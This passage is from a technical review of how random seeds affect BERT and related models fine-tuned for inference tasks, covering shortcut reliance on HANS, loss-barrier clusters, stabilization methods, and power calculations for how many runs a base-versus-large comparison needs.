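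Juneja and colleagues prefer a second measure, the distance from the mean of the larger cluster to the best model in the smaller one. That distance is 1.3 standard deviations on the lexical-overlap subset and 1.0 on MNLI, which supports their view that cluster membership reflects behavior on HANS more than general quality. The smaller cluster has only 12 models, so the position of its best model depends partly on chance and the comparison is not decisive. The negative correlation between MNLI accuracy and accuracy on constituent pairs is better evidence, because models that were worse overall would do worse on those pairs too.

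The team took both the accuracies and the convexity gaps from the same validation data, which further weakens these figures. Even so, someone with all 100 models could discard the whole smaller cluster by keeping only models that score above about 84.2% on MNLI. If scores in the larger cluster follow a bell curve, this rule would also discard roughly one in six of its models. A researcher with a single run couldn't apply the rule because they would have no other scores to compare it with.

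### How much of the spread the clusters explain

Weighting the clusters by size gives a mean of 27.6% and a standard deviation of 12.3 points on the lexical-overlap subset, which match the 28% and 12 points that McCoy and colleagues published. The difference between the cluster means accounts for 29% of the variance. Nearly all the rest comes from differences among the 88 models in the larger cluster, which have a standard deviation of 11 points. Belonging to the smaller cluster of 12 runs therefore reliably predicts a poor score, but scores in the larger cluster vary too much for membership alone to predict them precisely.

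Cluster membership is also a matter of degree, since models in the larger cluster that lie near the boundary behave a little more like those in the smaller one. A correlation of −0.65 means that a model's exact position accounts for at least 42% of the variance in its HANS score, compared with 29% for its cluster label. Clustering algorithms of this kind return as many groups as the user requests. When Juneja and colleagues repeated the analysis with RoBERTa, the algorithm again produced two groups, although the convexity gaps showed no clear clusters. The barriers between RoBERTa models were about as large as those between BERT models, but they did not follow the HANS scores.

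For BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, the evidence fits one large, loose group of runs with a small, fairly distinct group at its edge better than it fits two completely separate groups.

### Paraphrase, grammar and the course of training

The team repeated the experiment with a paraphrase task, fine-tuning 100 BERT models on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), about 400,000 pairs of questions labeled as duplicates or not. PAWS-QQP, the challenge set for this task, contains pairs with scrambled word order, such as "How is Perth better than Melbourne?" and "How is Melbourne better than Perth?". The models again formed two clusters, and cluster membership predicted the PAWS-QQP score.

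The differences were much smaller than on HANS, however. On PAWS-QQP, the mean F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 43.6 in the larger cluster and 42.4 in the smaller one. On QQP itself, the means were 87.9 and 87.2. The gap was seven standard deviations of the larger cluster on QQP and 2.4 on PAWS-QQP. The clusters therefore separate models by performance on QQP much better than by reliance on the shortcut, and Juneja and colleagues concede that reliance on word overlap may not be the right description of the difference.

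In a third task, judging whether English sentences are grammatical, all the substantial barriers came from one of the 48 models. That model also performed best on sentences from unfamiliar sources. This fits the pattern, but a single model is weak evidence.

Juneja and colleagues clustered the QQP models at three stages of fine-tuning to find out when a run's cluster is settled. Models near the center of either cluster moved closer to that center as training went on, while some poor models near the boundary drifted toward the larger cluster. The researchers infer that clusters trap runs and that an early measurement could predict a model's final heuristics. This is reasonable for runs that start well inside a cluster, but it is based on the paraphrase task, and they did not report the same analysis for MNLI.

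The classifier's random starting weights probably contribute to the clustering. Training the classifier layer by itself before fine-tuning the whole network largely removed the clusters. This step has a single best solution because it trains one layer on fixed inputs, so every run begins full fine-tuning from nearly the same weights.

### Comparing what the layers compute

Weights are one way to compare models, and the signals inside them are another. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, took the ten best and ten worst of the same 100 models on the non-entailed lexical-overlap subset and compared all 190 possible pairs in two ways:

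- In identity stitching, they ran the first layers of one model and passed the result directly to the remaining layers of another. If the combined network still labels MNLI pairs correctly, the two models represent the text in compatible ways at that point.
- Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the statistical structure of two layers' outputs on the same inputs. A score of 1 means that the structures match.

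Stitching two models together in the early layers barely reduced accuracy, regardless of which models were combined. Beyond about three quarters of the way through the network, stitching a good model to a poor one reduced accuracy significantly, but stitching two good models or two poor ones still barely reduced it. CKA also separated the good models from the poor ones in the later layers. The main text describes the CKA scores as higher between the groups than within them, which would mean that models were more similar across groups, but the distances in the appendix show that the groups are apart, as the conclusion requires.

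Both methods used only MNLI data, so they detect a difference that barely shows up in accuracy on the same data. They also show where in the models the difference lies, which the HANS scores and convexity gaps can't do. But the design can't establish that there are two kinds of model, because the study chose the extremes and left out the 80 models in between. The ends of a smooth range would differ in the same way. Brown and colleagues also did not try to recover the groups from the internal signals alone.

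Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, give a reason to expect a smooth range. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, then pruned the resulting model 12 times with different random seeds, each time removing about half of its attention heads, the units that move information between words. All 12 pruned networks stayed within 3 points of the full model on MNLI, but their accuracy on one HANS subcase ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. One trained model therefore contains parts that differ on HANS about as much as separate runs do.

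Bhaskar and colleagues found the same nine attention heads in all of these reduced networks, including more heavily pruned ones that failed on HANS almost completely, so the networks were not rival solutions built from different components. Four of the nine heads attend to words that occur in both premise and hypothesis. Removing three of the nine lowered accuracy on subject-object swaps from 86.7% to 3.6%, but lowered MNLI accuracy by only 2.9 points. The heads that detect overlap are therefore also necessary for overcoming the overlap heuristic, and other heads build on what they compute.

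If separate runs work the same way, the good and poor models would share a core and differ in how much they have added to it. That would fit the gradual boundary between the clusters and the similarity of the early layers. The experiment doesn't test this directly, since it prunes only one model. That model also scored far higher on swaps than any of McCoy and colleagues' 100 models, so it isn't typical of either cluster.

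### Later and larger models

No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have repeated the whole test on larger language models, with many fine-tuning seeds, a measure of connectivity and a challenge set for heuristics, though several have covered part of it.

The closest study, *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025), copied a network partway through training, added a small random change to one copy, trained both on identical data in identical order, and measured the barrier between the two resulting networks. Its language-model experiments used the MultiBERTs, fine-tuned on five tasks including two forms of inference, and OLMo, fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. Earlier and larger changes led to higher barriers. Longer pretraining did not reliably lower them, and for both inference tasks the fully pretrained checkpoint had the highest barriers of the three tested.

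Juneja and colleagues suggested that BERT forms clusters because it would benefit from longer pretraining, as RoBERTa received. Kwok and colleagues' results suggest that more pretraining may not bring runs together, although they measured barriers, not clusters, and did not use HANS. They also found little or no correlation between the barrier and the Euclidean distance between fine-tuned language models, so the close match between these two measures in the 100 BERT models may not hold for other models.

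In *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026) fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 with 8 to 9 billion parameters in English and in another language, then interpolated between the weights of the two versions. On NLI, accuracy was mostly flat along the line between them, with no barrier. On mathematics, most pairs were not linearly connected. The NLI result is encouraging, but the two versions differ in training language instead of seed, and the study measured accuracy instead of loss. Flat accuracy on ordinary NLI data also doesn't show whether the two versions rely on the same shortcuts.

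Image models behave more uniformly. In *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026), loss stayed low along straight lines between copies of CLIP, an image-text model, fine-tuned with three seeds that also changed the few training images. Earlier findings of this kind led to the belief that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint always share a basin. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) states this belief as a theorem and credits it to a 2020 study by Neyshabur and colleagues. That study used image classifiers, and the BERT clusters are a counterexample to the general claim. This matters in practice because averaging the weights of several runs, one of the remedies for seed effects, works well only when the average doesn't land on a barrier.

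### Reporting two groups with one mean

A mean and a standard deviation summarize a bell curve well. When runs fall into two groups, the mean may describe none of them.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the last attention layer and the output layer of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model 80 times with different seeds, then continued training on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The runs split clearly into two groups. One scored near zero because it never learned the answer format, and the other scored at least 25%, which is chance level. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of scores departs from the best-fitting distribution with a single peak, confirmed the split. Runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter version all fell into the second group. Similarly, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly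 from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that abilities appeared abruptly and at random during the pretraining of models with 14 to 410 million parameters.

Resetting layers disturbs a model more than changing the fine-tuning seed does, and the BERT runs are much less sharply divided. If the scores in each cluster are normally distributed, the combined distribution has a small second peak near 10%, followed by a dip only about a fifth lower than that peak, which would be hard to see in a histogram of 100 runs. About eight runs from the larger cluster would score below 16%, so the HANS score alone can't sort the runs into clusters. The overall mean and standard deviation, 27.6% and 12.3 points, are close to those of the larger cluster, 30.1% and 11.0 points.

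The smaller cluster matters more when a study has few runs. If 12 in 100 runs fall in it, a five-run study has a 53% chance of missing it, and a ten-run study has a 28% chance. A study needs 24 runs for a 95% chance of including at least one run from the smaller cluster. In a five-run study, replacing a typical run from the larger cluster with a typical one from the smaller lowers the mean by about 4 points.

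When runs form two clusters, a change in the mean score is also ambiguous. A new training method could raise the mean by about 2.5 points either by eliminating the smaller cluster without changing the other runs or by improving every run by that amount. Zhao and colleagues distinguish these cases by reporting the share of successful runs and their mean score. The equivalent for HANS is to publish every run's score and, where the models are available, each cluster's size, mean and standard deviation.

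## Attempts to make fine-tuning runs agree

Fine-tuning runs can disagree in three ways, and a remedy for one doesn't necessarily help with the others:

- A run can fail outright and end with a model no more accurate than one that always gives the most common label.
- Successful runs can differ in ordinary accuracy.
- Runs with the same ordinary accuracy can rely on shortcuts to different degrees, as McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models do.

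Much of the early work on stabilizing BERT fine-tuning appeared in three papers from 2020. They studied failed runs and ordinary accuracy, mostly on datasets far smaller than MNLI, and did not use challenge sets.

### Starting weights, data order and early stopping

McCoy and colleagues' runs can't show whether the classifier's starting weights or the order of the training data matters more. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, separated the two by giving each its own seed. They fine-tuned BERT-large with every combination of 25 sets of starting weights and 25 data orders on three small tasks: paraphrase (MRPC), entailment (RTE) and grammaticality (CoLA). For a larger sentiment task (SST), they used 15 of each, bringing the total across all four tasks to 2,100 runs. The table gives the standard deviation of the validation score, in points on a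 100-point scale.

| What varies | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6.1 | 6.9 | 10.1 | 0.28 |
| Data order only | 5.8 | 6.6 | 9.0 | 0.28 |
| Starting weights only | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 0.24 |

The starting weights and the order of the training data contribute about equally to the spread in results, and fixing one of them reduces the spread on the small tasks by only 3% to 11%. Most of the spread therefore depends on the particular combination of the two, or on randomness that neither seed controls. A few starting weights did well on all four tasks, but Dodge and colleagues did not find out why.

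Much of the spread on the small tasks comes from runs that failed. On SST, which had no reported failures, the standard deviation equals two or three of the 873 validation sentences.

Dodge and colleagues suggest starting more runs than the available computation can finish and stopping the weakest early. With enough computation for 20 complete MRPC runs, the best plan was to start 41, stop them all after 30% of training and finish the 11 most promising. This finds a better model with the same computation, but it doesn't make the runs agree. It also ranks runs by ordinary validation score, which was almost unrelated to HANS accuracy in the 100 BERT-large runs of D'Amour and colleagues. Early stopping would therefore catch failed runs but miss most of those that rely heavily on word overlap.

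### Why some runs fail

In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) tested two common explanations for failed runs of BERT-large. The first was that fine-tuning destroys what the model learned in pretraining. They found such damage mainly in the top 10 or so of the 24 layers, but failed runs also never learned the new task, and their training loss stayed at the level of guessing, so the damage looked like a consequence of failed training. The second explanation was that the datasets are too small. Cutting three datasets to 1,000 examples produced many more failures, but nearly all of them disappeared when the team trained for as many steps as on the full data.

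Failed runs, unlike successful ones, had vanishing gradients. The optimizer uses the gradient to change each weight, and in failed runs it was close to zero in the lower layers, so only the top of the network learned. Mosbach and colleagues recommended restoring a missing step in the optimizer and training for 20 epochs instead of three. They compared this with standard fine-tuning and with Mixout, an earlier method that keeps the weights close to their pretrained values. Each entry below is the mean over 25 seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

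| Method | RTE | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50.9 (4.5) | 84.0 (3.9) | 45.6 (25.6) |
| Mixout | 65.3 (7.9) | 87.8 (3.8) | 51.9 (20.9) |
| Corrected optimizer, 20 epochs | 67.3 (2.7) | 90.3 (0.8) | 62.1 (1.8) |

The RTE column shows why the mean and the spread should be considered separately. Always choosing the most common label scores 53%, so the standard method's average run failed. Its spread was fairly small because so many runs failed. Mixout raised the mean by 14 points but also increased the spread, probably because it prevented some runs from failing but not others.

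The new recipe improved both numbers on all three tasks. The remaining standard deviation of 2.7 points on RTE may not reflect any real difference between models. The development set has only 278 pairs, so independent changes in single answers could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.8 points.

The recipe is of little use for the BERT-base runs on MNLI. Mosbach and colleagues confirmed earlier reports that BERT-base is stable on these tasks, and all 100 of McCoy and colleagues' runs trained successfully.

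### The missing step in Adam

The missing step belongs to Adam, the optimizer normally used for BERT. Adam scales each update using running averages of the gradient and of its square. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first, and the original algorithm corrects for this. Devlin and colleagues left the correction out, and several popular software libraries copied their version. With the usual settings, the update at step *t* is then larger than intended by a factor of

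(1 − 0.9ᵗ) / √(1 − 0.999ᵗ)

Without bias correction, Adam's updates are about 6.5 times as large as they should be at step 10 and 3.2 times at step 100. Three epochs on RTE, in batches of 32, take about 234 steps, and the last update is still more than twice as large as it should be. On MNLI, the excess falls below 1% after about 3,900 of 36,800 steps.

In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-large with 50 seeds on each of four small datasets, with and without Adam's bias correction. Without the correction, 48% of the RTE runs scored below 55%, close to guessing. The correction sharply reduced the variance on all four datasets. On the full MNLI training set it neither helped nor hurt, as its formula would suggest.

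Another experiment used 1,000 MNLI pairs and 20 seeds. Standard three-epoch training gave a mean accuracy of 52.2% with a standard deviation of 4.2 points. Resetting the top layers to random values before fine-tuning raised the mean to 66.4% and cut the standard deviation to 0.6 points. Longer training gave 67.5% and 1.1 points, and combining the two gave 68.8% and 0.5 points. These large improvements solve a problem of small training sets, but models trained on the full MNLI data still disagree on HANS.

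Zhang and colleagues also simulated picking the best of many runs by validation score. The expected test score eventually fell as the number of runs grew, because the choice overfit the validation set. They recommend five or ten runs.

Fine-tuning can still be unstable. In *Persuasion Index*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa with ten seeds to predict which of two arguments people find more convincing. Mean accuracy was 69.7%, with a standard deviation of 13.9 points. On a test set of about 2,330 pairs, independent changes in single answers could account for at most one point of that deviation. The mean and standard deviation would fit a third of the runs staying at 50% and the others reaching 80%, but this is only a guess from those two numbers.

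Gong and colleagues present RoBERTa as a simple baseline and did not tune its training settings, but their significance tests compare their method with a single RoBERTa run, seed 42. With a spread this wide, another seed could have changed the result. They did not test for shortcuts.

### Averaging weights within a run

Stochastic weight averaging combines the weights from several points late in a training run into a single model. *How Emotionally Stable is ALBERT?* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2021) tested whether this makes models fine-tuned with different seeds agree on a challenge set as well as on ordinary data. The researchers fine-tuned ALBERT-large, a relative of BERT whose layers share weights, on film-review sentiment with ten seeds, with and without averaging. They then evaluated the models with CheckList, a method for writing small tests of abilities such as handling negation.

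One seed scored 90.8% on the ordinary validation data, about four points below the others, and averaging lowered it to 89.9%. The team excluded that seed. Mean accuracy, calculated from the published scores of the other nine, rose from 94.6% to 94.8% with averaging, a gain of one or two sentences out of 872. The standard deviation went from 0.32 to 0.47 points, but nine runs are too few to distinguish this from no change.

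On the CheckList tests, averaging lowered error rates slightly in most cases. The seeds differed most on a test that negates a positive statement with neutral words in between. Averaging helped most seeds on that test but made two of them much worse. Agreement on which examples the models got wrong rose only from 0.11 to 0.14, as measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

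With the first four seeds, agreement on the ordinary validation errors rose from 0.23 to 0.36, but the improvement shrank to 0.02 after Khurana and colleagues added five more seeds.

The effect is probably weak because the averaged weights all come from one run, so the result stays close to the solution that run was approaching. Averaging across runs would combine different solutions, but it can produce a poor model when a loss barrier separates them. The study also used sentiment analysis rather than NLI, so it is only indirect evidence about reliance on word overlap.

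### Changing the training data or the loss

Min and colleagues got the clearest reduction in spread on HANS by adding swapped pairs to MNLI. With these pairs, all 15 runs handled subject-object swaps almost perfectly, and the standard deviation fell from 17 points to at most about 2.

The effect on other constructions is harder to judge, because runs can vary a little or a lot around a mean well below 100%. Results on passives may even have become less consistent, since every run had failed on them before and some may have improved more than others. It is also unclear whether runs became more consistent on the entailed lexical-overlap pairs, where mean accuracy fell.

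Debiased training keeps the original data and changes the loss. In a common version, a researcher first trains a weak model that can use only a suspect cue, such as word overlap. The researcher then trains the main model with less weight on the pairs that the weak model labels correctly, so the main model learns more from those the weak model gets wrong.

Giving more weight to MNLI's few exceptions to the overlap rule should raise mean accuracy on the non-entailed pairs, but it could either narrow or widen the spread across seeds. It strengthens the evidence against the shortcut, but it also makes the outcome depend more on a few examples and when they appear in training. When Zhou and colleagues chose checkpoints on challenge data, they found that a higher mean does not guarantee a smaller spread.

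Published standard deviations can show whether a method makes fine-tuning runs agree more closely only if they come from enough runs. A standard deviation from five runs has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. With five runs per method, one standard deviation has to be about three times the other before the difference is distinguishable from chance. Differences are harder to detect in scores for HANS as a whole, because these dilute changes on the non-entailed lexical-overlap subset.

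### The argument that the variance is harmless

All these remedies are based on the assumption that differences between runs are a problem. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, argues that in standard training these differences result mostly from the finite size of test sets. An earlier version, titled *Calibrated Chaos*, described the variance as harmless and inevitable in its subtitle.

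The argument that differences between seeds are "harmless" is based on 60,000 copies of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Their test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so a good seed's advantage was specific to particular images and would not carry over to new ones.

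He then estimated how much the runs differ in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar examples. He took the variance of the runs' test scores, subtracted the part that independent errors would produce, and multiplied the rest by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of test examples. Apart from that factor, which is almost 1, this is the covariance term of Zhou and colleagues, so the same calculation works for their results and for the 100 BERT runs.

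| Model and test | SD of test accuracy | Estimated SD of true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| BERT-base, MRPC | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large, MRPC | 2.24 | 2.08 |
| BERT-base, MNLI | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| BERT-base, HANS | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| BERT-base, non-entailed lexical overlap | 12 | 12 |

Nearly all the spread disappears for the image classifier but almost none does for HANS, so the runs really differ in how they handle sentences of this kind. The estimate applies only to sentences from the HANS templates, but runs that score higher on one construction also tend to score higher on others. The published standard deviations of the five lexical-overlap subcases imply an average correlation of about 0.8 between subcase scores, whereas the image classifiers' scores on their two halves were almost unrelated.

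Jordan reports the same kind of exception. He trained 1,000 image classifiers on ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, and estimated that the standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary test images and 0.257 on sketches. He concludes that runs can differ substantially when the test data differ from the training data, but does not explain why. His other exception is BERT-large on MRPC, which he attributes to unstable training.

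Jordan proves that some variance between runs is inevitable on any finite test set if the training procedure is calibrated. Calibration means, for example, that when 30% to 40% of runs label a group of images "cat", 30% to 40% of those images are cats. It also implies that two runs disagree as often as one run is wrong.

Fine-tuned BERT doesn't meet this condition. McCoy and colleagues' models disagree on 6.9% of MNLI pairs but get about 16% wrong, and on the non-entailed lexical-overlap subset they disagree on at most about 34% and get 72% wrong. The proof therefore doesn't apply to these runs, and the experiment with swapped pairs shows that at least some of their variance is avoidable.

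Jordan's conclusion holds up better for ordinary accuracy. The estimated 0.16 points on MNLI is so small that someone with similar sentence pairs would gain almost no accuracy by choosing among seeds.

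## How many runs a base-versus-large comparison needs

Copies of one model fine-tuned with different seeds will keep differing in how much they rely on shortcuts unless researchers add the right examples to the training data. A comparison of a smaller model with a larger one therefore needs enough runs to separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed, and a short calculation gives that number.

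### Deriving the rule

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a base model and a large model *n* times each, with independent seeds, and scores every run on the same challenge set. Let σ_B and σ_L be the standard deviations of the base and large models' scores across runs. Let Δ be the true gap, the difference between the two models' average scores over unlimited runs.

Averaging *n* runs divides the variance by *n*, so the two averages have variances σ_B²/n and σ_L²/n. The variance of a difference between independent quantities is the sum of their variances. The measured gap between the averages therefore has a standard error of

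SE = √((σ_B² + σ_L²)/n)

If size made no difference, the measured gap would fall within 1.96 standard errors of zero 95% of the time. A two-sided test at the 5% level counts a gap as significant only if it lies outside that range, which limits false positives to one in twenty comparisons where size has no effect.

The test must also have a good chance of finding a gap that exists. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe this chance, called statistical power, as the probability that a test will successfully detect a true effect. Researchers often treat 80% as the minimum. In a bell curve, 80% of the values lie above a point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean. The measured gap will therefore pass the 1.96 mark 80% of the time if the true gap is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting Δ equal to 2.80 × SE, squaring both sides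 and solving for *n* gives

n = 7.85 × (σ_B² + σ_L²) / Δ²

The constant 7.85 depends only on the chosen error rates and rises to about 10.5 for 90% power. The two models' variances are added, so one noisy model is enough to make the comparison require many runs. Because the gap is squared, halving it quadruples the number of runs needed.

The size of the test set does not appear, because the two standard deviations already include its effect.

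The same quantities determine how often a run of the large model beats a run of the base model. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends this probability of outperforming as a criterion for comparing methods, and estimates it by counting wins over pairs of runs. If scores are normally distributed, both this probability and *n* depend only on Δ divided by √(σ_B² + σ_L²). For example, a study needs 18 runs per model if the large model wins three out of four pairings.

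### Base and large models on three tests

The run counts below come from applying the rule to the ten-seed means and standard deviations that Zhou and colleagues published for BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The counts are rounded up, and the last column assumes normally distributed scores.

| Test | Family | Base | Large | Gap | Runs per model | Chance that one large run beats one base run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
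| HANS | BERT | 62.31 ± 1.51 | 72.42 ± 1.78 | 10.11 | 1 | over 99% |
| HANS | RoBERTa | 72.45 ± 1.02 | 75.90 ± 0.99 | 3.45 | 2 | 99% |
| HANS | XLNet | 66.29 ± 1.08 | 75.75 ± 1.22 | 9.46 | 1 | over 99% |
| Negation | BERT | 55.37 ± 0.65 | 62.25 ± 1.55 | 6.88 | 1 | over 99% |
| Negation | RoBERTa | 57.39 ± 0.63 | 60.03 ± 2.04 | 2.64 | 6 | 89% |
| Negation | XLNet | 57.18 ± 0.56 | 60.46 ± 3.25 | 3.28 | 8 | 84% |
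| Word overlap | BERT | 59.57 ± 0.90 | 64.48 ± 1.71 | 4.91 | 2 | 99% |
| Word overlap | RoBERTa | 63.38 ± 0.98 | 63.10 ± 1.71 | −0.28 | 389 | 44% |
| Word overlap | XLNet | 63.70 ± 2.04 | 67.47 ± 2.37 | 3.77 | 6 | 89% |

For BERT on HANS, the formula gives 7.85 × (1.51² + 1.78²) / 10.11², or 0.4 runs per model, so one run of each would be enough if the researcher already knew the standard deviations. Estimating them takes at least two runs of each. One run is also enough on ordinary MNLI data, where the large versions lead by 1.9 to 2.7 points and no standard deviation exceeds 0.28.

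Comparisons on the stress tests need more runs. On negation, the large versions of RoBERTa and XLNet score about 3 points higher than the base versions, and detecting that difference reliably takes six to eight runs per model. On the word-overlap test, RoBERTa's base version is ahead by about a quarter of a point, and detecting a gap that small would take 389 runs of each version. The result would have no practical use. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* warns that a large enough sample can make any difference statistically significant, however small.

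In all three families, the large model's scores on the negation test vary more across seeds than the base model's. The standard deviation is 2.4 times as large for BERT, 3.2 times for RoBERTa and 5.8 times for XLNet. With ten runs per model, chance alone would seldom produce a ratio above 2, so these differences are probably real. The large models also have higher standard deviations on the word-overlap test, but the ratios are smaller and could be due to chance.

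This matters for planning because trial runs take less computation on the base model. Someone who measured the spread of XLNet-base on the negation test and assumed that XLNet-large had the same spread would conclude that one run of each was enough, but the table gives eight of each. The runs don't have to be divided equally. The total is smallest when each model's number of runs is proportional to its standard deviation, and for this comparison two base runs and nine large ones have the same power as eight of each. However, large runs take more computation, and two base runs give a very poor estimate of the base model's spread.

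The run counts in the table are based on measured gaps, which are only estimates of the true ones. The 95% confidence interval for XLNet's gain on negation is 0.9 to 5.6 points. A study would need 97 runs per model if the true gain were at the lower end, and three if it were at the upper end. For this kind of reason, Card and colleagues advise against computing power from the observed outcome of a single experiment. A researcher planning a new comparison should choose the smallest gap that would matter and put that into the formula.

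### A subset with a 12-point deviation

Average scores over all of HANS vary less across seeds than the scores that measure shortcut reliance most directly. On the non-entailed lexical-overlap subset, the 100 BERT-base runs had a standard deviation of 12 points. If a larger model had the same standard deviation, the rule would become 7.85 × 288 / Δ².

| True gap | Runs per model for 80% power | Power with five runs per model | Chance that single runs come out in the wrong order |
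|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 6 | 64% | 12% |
| 10 points | 23 | 21% | 28% |
| 5 points | 91 | 9% | 38% |

The last column is calculated from the standard deviation of the difference between two runs, which is 12 × √2, or 17 points. A true advantage of 10 points is 0.59 standard deviations, and 28% of a normal distribution lies more than 0.59 standard deviations below its mean. So more than a quarter of studies with one run of each model would find that the worse model relies less on word overlap.

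Five runs per model reduce the chance of a wrong order to about 9%, but a true gap of 10 points would still usually go undetected. With a known standard deviation of 12 points, an observed gap is significant only if it exceeds about 15 points, so every significant result would overstate the true gap by at least half. Card and colleagues describe this exaggeration as a general risk of underpowered experiments, along with significant results that have the wrong sign. If only significant findings are published, the literature will be distorted.

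Twenty-three runs per model are feasible at this scale. Each run takes an hour or less on a single Cloud TPU, so all 46 would take no more than two days. The same comparison for a 5-point gap would take about a week.

The standard deviation of 12 points is fairly reliable for BERT-base because it comes from 100 runs. The true value is probably between 10.5 and 13.9, so detecting a 10-point gap would take between 18 and 31 runs of each model. This assumes that BERT-large has the same standard deviation. If BERT-large's were 20 points, the comparison would need 43 runs of each model.

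Testing on all of HANS doesn't avoid the problem. A 10-point gap confined to the subset moves the overall score by only 1.7 points, and detecting that change takes 16 runs per model, given the BERT deviations in the table above. The comparison of BERT-base and BERT-large needs so few runs only because their overall gap is 10 points, about six times as large.

According to *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, a difference between two single runs must exceed 2.77 standard deviations (1.96 × √2) to be larger than the ordinary variation between seeds. On the lexical-overlap subset, this threshold is 33 points. The study also uses the rule derived above, with the same standard deviation for both systems, to estimate how many seeds its measures of disparity between groups of speakers need. The largest estimate, for small differences between accents, is 94 seeds, which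 the study describes as "more than anyone will train".

### Test examples and training runs

Before most of these seed studies appeared, Card and colleagues used power analysis to ask how many test examples are needed to compare two finished language-processing models. They studied noise from the choice of test examples, not from the seed. They mainly report the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest improvement that an experiment has 80% power to find. For the leading systems of May 2020, it was about 0.67 points on the 9,796 matched MNLI test pairs and 1.62 points on the 1,725 pairs of the MRPC paraphrase test. Papers claimed an average improvement of 0.63 points on MRPC. Card and colleagues estimate that only 46% of past claims of improvement across the tasks they examined would have had adequate power.

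An analysis of this kind can make a challenge set look far more precise than it is. If two fine-tuned models disagree on a third of the 5,000 pairs in the lexical-overlap subset, the minimum detectable effect for those two particular models is about 2.3 points. But if the question is whether BERT-large relies less on the shortcut than BERT-base across fine-tuning runs, and the study has only one run of each, the minimum detectable effect is 2.80 × 17, or 48 points.

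Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) compared both kinds of noise directly in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, which adapted large models to reason in Greek. After weeks of interpreting differences between training recipes, they trained one configuration of a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model three times with different seeds. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and the test invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

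They describe the training variation as roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points from using 1,000 test questions. The comparison is loose because it sets a spread between runs against the width of an error bar. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, the sampling standard deviation is about 1.7 points, and the training standard deviation is 2.5 times that.

The ratio of seed variation to sampling variation differs widely between tests, so the ratio for Greek reasoning can't be assumed to hold for NLI. For a BERT-base run that gets 28% of the lexical-overlap subset right, the choice of pairs contributes a standard error of 0.6 points, compared with 12 points from the seed. On MNLI, the choice of pairs contributes more than the seed. Sampling 9,815 pairs gives a standard error of 0.37 points for a model with 84% accuracy, while the seed contributes 0.24. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing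 and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, found the same pattern in the 25 MultiBERTs, where the variance from sampling MNLI pairs was 2.9 times the variance between runs.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos used the same formula as above with 90% power. Detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting one of 3.2 points about 40, more than they could run. They also acknowledge that three runs give a very imprecise estimate of a standard deviation. The 95% interval for theirs is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the number of seeds needed to detect the 6.3-point effect could be anywhere from 3 to about 400.

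The benchmark in the Greek experiment includes logic problems whose answers are "true", "false" or "unknown". In one configuration, changing the seed cut the model's accuracy on "true" problems from 84.7% to 17.3%, with no change in the other two classes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute this to a shift in how readily the model answers "unknown", not to a loss of reasoning ability. A shift like this changes many answers at once, as it does on HANS when one BERT run answers "entailment" more readily than another.

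### Earlier advice on the number of seeds

Researchers knew before anyone fine-tuned BERT that single runs were unreliable. In *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, Reimers and Gurevych (2018) compared a method with itself to show how often single runs mislead. For each of seven tasks, such as finding names in text, they trained 100,000 copies of one recurrent network with different seeds. They split the copies at random into two groups and treated the groups as different methods. A correct procedure should find a significant difference between them about 5% of the time.

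| How the two identical methods were compared | Significant differences, across the seven tasks |
|---|---|
| One run of each | 11% to 34% |
| The best of 50 runs of each, chosen on development data | 9% to 29% |
| The average of 25 runs of each | 4.6% to 5.2% |

The significance test worked correctly in the first two cases, since the two trained networks did differ. The mistake is to conclude from this that the methods differ. Choosing the best of many runs barely helps, because development scores predicted test scores poorly, with a rank correlation of at most 0.42 and close to zero on one task.

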